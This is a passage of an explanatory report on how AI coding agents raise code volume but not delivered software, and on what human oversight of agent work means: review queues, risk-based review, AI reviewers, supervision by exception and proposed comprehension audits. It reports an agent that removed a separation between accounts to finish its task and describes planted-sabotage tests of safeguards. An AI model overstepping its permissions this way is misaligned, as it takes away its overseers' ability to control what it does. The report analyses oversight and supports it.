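Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains beyond merged pull requests, which are not yet a product that anybody uses. They used the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers and Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had apparently not adopted AI would have been a worse comparison, because many were using it privately.

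The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A *commit* is a set of related edits that the developer saves together, and a *release* is a numbered version of the software for people to use.

| Measure of output | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
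| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by about 40% and releases by only 10%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, and they summarise it with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. A value of 0.25 is close to zero, where extra drafts are useless without extra human work, and far from the very high values at which drafts can replace that work altogether.

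A small example shows how close. Suppose output depends equally on drafts (*D*) and human effort (*R*), both of which start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

output = (½*D*⁻³ + ½*R*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the number of drafts doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Adding more drafts can never raise output by more than 26%. If drafts and human effort were perfect substitutes, doubling the drafts would raise output by 50%, and adding more would keep raising it without limit. These percentages are not estimates for real teams, because this example assumes equal weights.

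Review can't explain the whole decline in the table. Most of the decline is between lines and files, before any reviewer sees the code, and much of that probably comes from agents writing longer code for the same job. The number of releases is also a rough measure of delivery, because a team that ships every Friday makes one release a week whether it has finished five changes or 50. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, muratbuffalo (2026) objects to economists imposing a "production hierarchy" on the messy, non-linear work of software engineering.

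App usage provides a check that does not depend on counting releases. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the extra apps were poor, or people had not found them yet. The analysis leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Wharton's Mack Institute and the Chicago AI Incubator paid for part of the project.

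Engineering Enablement asks whether the fall-off is a lasting limit of software engineering or a sign that organisations have not yet adapted. The elasticity can't answer this, because the researchers inferred it from the same fall-off. In the example, doubling both *R* and *D* would double output, so a team that moves people from writing to reviewing could increase its output by much more than 26%.

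Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, measured delivered work inside companies. They used records from Jellyfish, another seller of engineering analytics, that cover more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. They also compared companies before and after adoption, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives the main results. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which teams completed tasks and larger features in their planning software did not change by a statistically significant amount. The tasks did not become larger or more complex either, so a change in the tasks does not explain why the completion rate failed to rise with the amount of code.

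At these companies, the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes almost doubled.

Companies responded by having 14% more of their staff review code. But pull requests rose 23%, so each reviewer still had about 8% more to look at. In the queueing model, a reviewer who was already busy 80% of the time would take 46% longer per change after an 8% increase, which is close to what Chen and Stratton found. The match is partly luck, since a reviewer who was busy 60% of the time would take only 13% longer. In the model, a modest mismatch can still cause a delay of this size, even without the extra corrections.

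Slower review is a plausible reason features did not arrive faster, but there could be others. In a post about an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish suggests that teams may have been waiting for design decisions, spending the time they saved on tests and old problems, or giving AI only low-priority work. Jellyfish also reported there that pull requests were moving faster, the opposite of the later finding. The earlier version covered fewer companies, and they may have been using simpler tools.

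CircleCI's figures also suggest that extra code gets stuck before release. Activity on its system rose 59%, while the median team got 7% fewer changes through on its main branch, the version it ships from. Failed builds and slow review may both account for some of that.

Chen and Stratton think the bottleneck could shrink if AI's code gets good enough to need less review, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), though their data do not yet show this. AI could also take over more of the reviewing. By March 2026, 80% of the companies had some AI review, but it produced only 23% of review comments. The company in He and colleagues' study had gone much further with AI review, which is one reason to treat it as unusual.

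### Limits on the size of changes

The best step size for one person depends on her overhead and the model's error rate. On a team, the size of a change also affects everyone whose work is behind it in the review queue. A reviewer who opens a 2,000-line pull request in the morning may leave six short ones waiting until the afternoon.

Suppose 9.5 changes arrive a day and the reviewer can handle ten. If some reviews take much longer than others, as in the simple model, the average change spends two days in review. If every review took the same time, the average would be just over one day, even though the reviewer would do the same amount of work. Limiting the size of changes moves a team towards this second case by making review times more even.

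Splitting changes also adds work, because the reviewer has to understand the context of each piece. At 9.5 changes a day, she has almost no time for that. If splitting added 5% to her total work, she would be busy 99.75% of the time, and the average time in the queue would rise to about 21 working days even if all reviews took equally long. A team should free up some of the reviewer's time before it introduces a limit. The limit does become more useful as agents write more, since the share of pull requests with 500 lines or more rose from 10% to 14% at He and colleagues' company.

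### Review by risk

A team can also free up time by not reviewing everything. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day, each review takes half an hour, and 12 changes arrive daily. She can review only 10, so the queue grows by two every day.

Eight of the 12 changes affect bookings or payments. One in five of those contains a fault, she catches 60% of the faults, and each one she catches saves the hotel ten hours. Reviewing one of these changes takes 30 minutes and saves an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × 600 = 72 minutes. The other four changes affect only wording and layout. One in 50 contains a fault, and catching it saves an hour, so a review saves less than a minute on average. If she skips these four, she has eight changes a day to review, and the average one gets through review in half a day.

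The main risk is sorting a change into the wrong group. If the team puts one in 20 of the risky changes in the harmless group, it loses about 29 minutes a day, ten times what it loses by skipping the harmless ones. It still saves time, because reviewing the four skipped changes would have taken two hours. A rule that sorted by length would have let through the diff that shut out the day-room guests, which had only six lines. Sorting by what the code does, so that anything involving bookings gets a review, would have caught it. The reviewer can also check a random tenth of the supposedly harmless changes, which lets the team measure how well its sorting works and raises the average time in review only from 0.5 to 0.63 days.

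Some teams will want an AI reviewer to do the sorting or to approve the harmless group by itself. An automated review might shorten the queue, but it may not count as oversight. Engineering Enablement describes a survey of 860 Microsoft developers, who wanted AI tools to look for complicated logical flaws before a person reviews a change but did not want those tools to approve anything automatically. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to track the code that people no longer look at.

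### Planned time for reviewers

Review capacity depends mostly on how people spend their day. Suppose the hotel's five programmers have 30 working hours a day between them, and each change takes three hours to write and half an hour to review. They can finish 30/3.5, or about 8.6, changes a day, and spend about 4.3 hours reviewing them.

An agent then cuts the writing time, including the author's own check, to one hour per change. If the team keeps reviewing for 4.3 hours a day and writes for the rest, it produces almost 26 changes a day but still finishes only 8.6. If it reviews for ten hours, it finishes 20, which is 2.3 times as many, but reviewing now takes up a third of the day instead of a seventh. Many programmers would not choose that job, and they may not be able to review carefully for that long.

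Some spare review capacity is also worth having. When 9.5 changes arrive a day, each spends an average of two days with a reviewer who can handle ten a day. If she could handle 11.5, which would take another 45 minutes of reviewing time a day, the average would fall to half a day. She would spend more of the day with nothing to review, which a manager might mistake for waste.

Sharing a queue also helps, provided the reviewers all know the code well enough. If two reviewers have separate queues and each gets 9.5 changes a day, a change takes two days on average. If whoever is free takes the next change, the average falls to about one day. At He and colleagues' company, a few people did a great deal of the reviewing, while the median reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month. The work may have been possible to spread more evenly, unless the others did not know enough to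 comment.

He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as output, and set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. Nobody has yet tested this advice in a trial. The company in their study had a target only for merged pull requests, which it met. To keep commenting on 39% of them as volume tripled, its reviewers would have needed to comment on nearly twice as many as they did.

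## What human oversight means when checks are automated or skipped

A team with a target for human review can meet it with approvals that nobody thought about. An approval amounts to oversight only if the person giving it had a fair chance of noticing a fault and stopping it. For that, five conditions have to hold:

1. She sees the output that matters.
2. She understands it well enough to recognise a fault.
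3. She has time to judge it.
4. She may refuse it.
5. Her refusal still changes what happens.

A sign-off can be meaningless if even one condition fails. If the hotel programmer doesn't read a script that deletes old bookings until after it has run, she can't restore the bookings, even with plenty of time to review the script and the power to reject it. If each of the five conditions held for nine sign-offs in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%. In practice, the conditions tend to fail together, because a reviewer with too many changes has little time for each and gradually loses track of how the system works.

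### Three sign-offs

In February 2025 Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* for building software by telling a model what to change and ignoring the code. Suppose the hotel's manager vibe-codes an app that lets staff vote on the menu for their summer party. He tries it on his phone, asks for bigger buttons and deletes the app a week later. He sees and understands what the app does, and if he dislikes it he can pass round a sheet of paper instead. That is enough oversight for this app, even though nobody has read its code, because reading the code would take longer than fixing anything that went wrong.

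If he later used the same app to collect guests' passport numbers, the way it stores data would matter far more than its buttons, and he can't check the storage by tapping buttons. The code wouldn't have changed, so there would be no new diff to prompt anyone to review it.

Suppose an agent changes the colour of some text on the booking site, and an AI reviewer approves and merges the change. No person saw the change, so nobody oversaw it. Somebody may still oversee the arrangement by deciding which changes the AI may approve, reading a sample of its decisions and withdrawing its permission if they are poor. The five conditions then apply to her and to those decisions. If she reads the sample once a quarter, a bad change could be live for three months before she finds it. That delay hardly matters for a text colour, but it would for a refund rule.

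Researchers who direct many agents are in a harder position. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes an invented team whose software trains a model under many different settings, gives each result a combined score and automatically sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. Coding agents wrote about 70% of this software. When a training run stops early, the software fills in its missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that crashed could rank first. The team's lead believes that the software leaves such runs out, and does not know whether one has ever ranked first, even though somebody reviewed every pull request and all the automated tests passed.

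The lead sees a ranking but not the filled-in scores, and he misunderstands how the software produces the ranking. He may reject a result, but other teams could already be using it by then.

### AI reviewers working alone

Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of AI reviewers that approve code changes alone. The most relevant figure comes from Anthropic, which both sells and uses such a reviewer. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

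These bugs had got past whatever checks the company used at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a gain, though about two thirds would still have reached users. The analysis covers only bugs that people missed, so it can't show how many bugs Claude would have missed that people caught. A company would need to know that before letting Claude review alone. In the earlier study of 179 pull requests, ChatGPT raised only a tenth of the points that human reviewers had raised, though models have improved since. Anthropic also gives no count of false alarms.

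It describes the code as written by its engineers, so the result does not show whether Claude misses the same mistakes in code that Claude wrote, which is now the usual situation.

A second AI reviewer could be much less useful than it appears if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60 of 100 faulty changes. A second reviewer of equal skill, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would catch 24 of the remaining 40 and leave 16. But if 30 of those 40 break rules that nobody has written down, such as the one about day rooms, at least those 30 will get through however many models review the code.

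In *Miscellaneous Thoughts About Building Stuff with AI in July 2026*, Ozar (2026) advises programmers to have one vendor's model review code that another vendor's model wrote. This is a practitioner's opinion. The practice could help with faults that come from one model's habits, but not with missing information. He also describes a difficult piece of work that went through ten rounds of AI review. The reviewer found serious bugs every time, but someone still had to notice that the rounds were not solving the problem. Ozar thinks he should have thrown the code away much sooner, and he recommends having the reviewing model examine the original specification before the other model starts again.

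A company could plant faults to measure what its AI reviewers miss. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage experiments and sees whether its usual safeguards catch the sabotage. To test whether the reviewers share the writing model's blind spots, the company would have to include faults that the writing model tends to make.

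### What a person should have to approve

When a person must approve every change, nobody has to guess beforehand which changes are dangerous. The diff that shut out the day-room guests was six lines long and looked routine. Reading every change also keeps the reviewer familiar with how the system works, which helps her when it breaks. Software can still do much of the checking before she starts. In *Four reviews before I see the code*, the developer acts as "the last gate, not the first" by having an automated review run on each draft and its findings fixed before reading the change.

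Requiring a reviewer to approve every change fails when changes arrive faster than the reviewer can read them, because the reviewer can keep approving changes without reading them. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command after dozens of harmless requests, few people noticed it.

Requiring approval only for risky or irreversible actions lets the programmer focus on the cases where refusing matters most. Suppose the hotel's agents take 200 actions a day, ten of which delete data, move money or send messages to guests, and she has half an hour to check them. Checking only those ten gives her three minutes for each, instead of nine seconds for each of the 200. It is also often easier to tell whether an action can be undone than whether it is right.

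But someone has to decide which actions count as risky, and a harmful action may not look risky. Rentier Digital, a blog about building software with AI, describes an agent that found a more efficient way to finish its task through a different account. In one commit, it removed a months-old separation between accounts. The agent had done what its user asked and had no information about why the separation mattered. A rule that stopped only deletions and payments would have let this commit through.

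Supervision by exception means a person steps in only when something goes wrong. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a version in which a coordinating program continuously hands agents work from a backlog. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, included this approach in his "Steps of AI Adoption", which run from 0 to 4. In Bodkin and colleagues' summary, an organisation at step 3 relies on automatic reviews and on controls over what its agents take in, and people manage by exception. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and said it was pushing towards step 4.

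The best argument for this approach is that nobody can read the work of a thousand agents. Software applies the same checks at any hour, without rushing approvals to get through a backlog. People can then spend their time on failures, which probably teach them more than routine approvals do. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to reorganising software development around agents, adds that controls designed for human work no longer suit the work once agents do the building, while planning, review and release still run at human speed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in customers rebuilding those controls, but the queueing model shows that the problem is real.

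A person can respond only to exceptions that reach her. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty, and the monitoring software flags 70% of the faulty changes and 5% of the good ones. She gets 63 alerts, 14 of them for real faults. The software doesn't flag the other six faults, so she can't catch them by checking the alerts more carefully.

She also has to repair work she has not been following. Bodkin and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose the skills needed to oversee it.

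Bodkin and colleagues accept that people can't read everything, but would therefore require proof that somebody understands what the agents built and can explain it. Approvals, passing tests and short review times can look good even when nobody understands the system, as happened in the invented team. Asking the people responsible to explain their work tests their understanding directly, and a company can limit the effort this takes by asking about only a sample of the work.

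### The AI laboratories' own figures

AI laboratories offer the clearest current example of researchers approving work by many agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also says human code review has become a bottleneck.

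According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported in September that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition does not require the person to understand what they approve.

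OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, reports that in mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work. If checking took a tenth as long as the agents' work, it would take about two and a half hours of each person's day. At ten agent-days per human day, checking would take the full eight-hour day.

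OpenAI's researchers still intervene often in their agents' work. Over the previous six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This is evidence that researchers could change what their agents did and were watching at least some of the time. If the share falls, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the agents have improved or the researchers have stopped looking. The figure also excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't show how often an agent went wrong without anyone stepping in.

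The laboratories reported all these numbers about themselves. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI used its own metrics when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

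None of the figures measures understanding, although some staff have commented on it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In Anthropic's June report, an employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These remarks may not be typical.

### What people learn when they delegate

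Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who use AI still learn enough to check its work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at the same time. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short coding exercises with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, built on the now old GPT-4o, that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

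The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27 (p = 0.01). They were not clearly faster, though they all finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them themselves. The debugging gap is worrying for oversight because reviewers also have to find errors.

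The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the participants with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
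| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people who generated code and then questioned the assistant about it took only four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and they scored more than twice as high. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the best scorers may simply have been more eager to learn. But questioning the assistant added little time, so it may be worth trying for programmers.

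The quiz came straight after the tasks and covered a single library. It did not test whether people could find faults in an agent's pull request, or whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies like this one do not measure AI's effect on skills at the scale people now use it. Ordinary records, such as grades, do not isolate that effect either. In one of the paper's pilot analyses, students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

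Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme. Their conclusion runs against the company's commercial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, makes the same point about studies by AI vendors.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the people responsible for what a laboratory's agents produce, much as a university examines a doctoral candidate, to find out whether anyone understands it. Expert auditors, preferably from outside the company, first learn how the laboratory works. They then choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method. One contribution may consist of hundreds of commits or agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it.

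The auditors study the code, results and records without telling the contributors. If they decide to go ahead, they call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. For about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they made, why they made it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody can answer for each important aspect. The depth of understanding required depends on the subject:

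| Required understanding | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, the software's behaviour and the process that the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

For the model's internals, contributors need to know only as much as the rest of the industry does.

The lead of the invented team describes his software's design well, and the gap in his understanding appears only when an auditor asks to see where the software leaves out unfinished runs, so his team would fail. In the paper's other invented case, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. He admits he can't justify discarding the first, but his team would pass, with recommendations, because he can explain what he did and what he doesn't know. An audit tests only whether people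 understand their work, so it can pass unsound research.

A team with a gap in a less important area gets a conditional pass and a deadline. If a team fails, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Managers may not hold a failure against individuals, since people who fear for their jobs have a reason to bluff.

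A laboratory would not need many audits to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of its contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99. If only one in 20 would fail, the laboratory needs 90 audits for the same chance. When failures are that rare, auditors would do better to look for warning signs than to choose at random.

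Bodkin and colleagues looked for one such sign, a decline in reviewers' comments, in 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in 2024. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% on the others.

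If those figures hold for the same projects, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, across nearly three times as much code. Similarly, the average reviewer at He and colleagues' company kept commenting on about the same number of changes as volume grew.

The share of pull requests that got a human review changed much less. It stayed near 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI. It was typically eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The share fell most clearly among accounts that merge hundreds of pull requests a quarter, from about half to less than 30%, though the drop was smaller in projects that were active throughout.

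Fewer comments per line may mean that reviewers pay less attention. But wordier code and comments from AI reviewers could explain part of the drop, and the line counts include machine-generated files. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures only as clues about where to look.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months full-time, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of the laboratory's staff time, not counting onboarding and access. Each audit would take roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours. Seven staff hours seems modest for work that took a team weeks, but auditors may be harder to find, since they need the same expertise as the researchers they question. Such an audit would make no sense for the hotel's booking form, a change that would take half an hour to write by hand.

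One objection to the proposal is that nobody fully understands why modern AI models behave as they do. The audit does not cover this question, which makes it feasible but leaves out the part of the work that people understand least. Another objection is that auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would like the law to eventually require audits by accredited outsiders whom the laboratory does not choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test what its staff understand.

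A pilot would also be hard to interpret. If the auditors found few gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audit was bad at exposing ignorance, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot could not show which. It also would not show whether teams that pass let fewer faults through. Testing that would require following the audited work for months and comparing teams that passed with teams that failed.

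### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act writes several of the five conditions into law. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Bodkin and colleagues note that the law is unclear about how much overseers must understand. The law also sets no minimum time for a decision, so an overseer could have all these powers but too little time to use them.

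A commentary by SAIG suggests that organisations put the article into practice by training staff to recognise automation bias, setting written rules for when they must disregard the system's output, and regularly reviewing the cases in which they did. If reviewers found no such cases after thousands of decisions, they would have good reason to check whether anyone was still judging the output.

High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants and those that banks use to assess borrowers. The hotel's booking form and an AI laboratory's internal experiments would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 generally would not apply to most of the loops described so far.

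The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU rules for their sector. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a listed system on the market before 2 December 2027 will generally have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.
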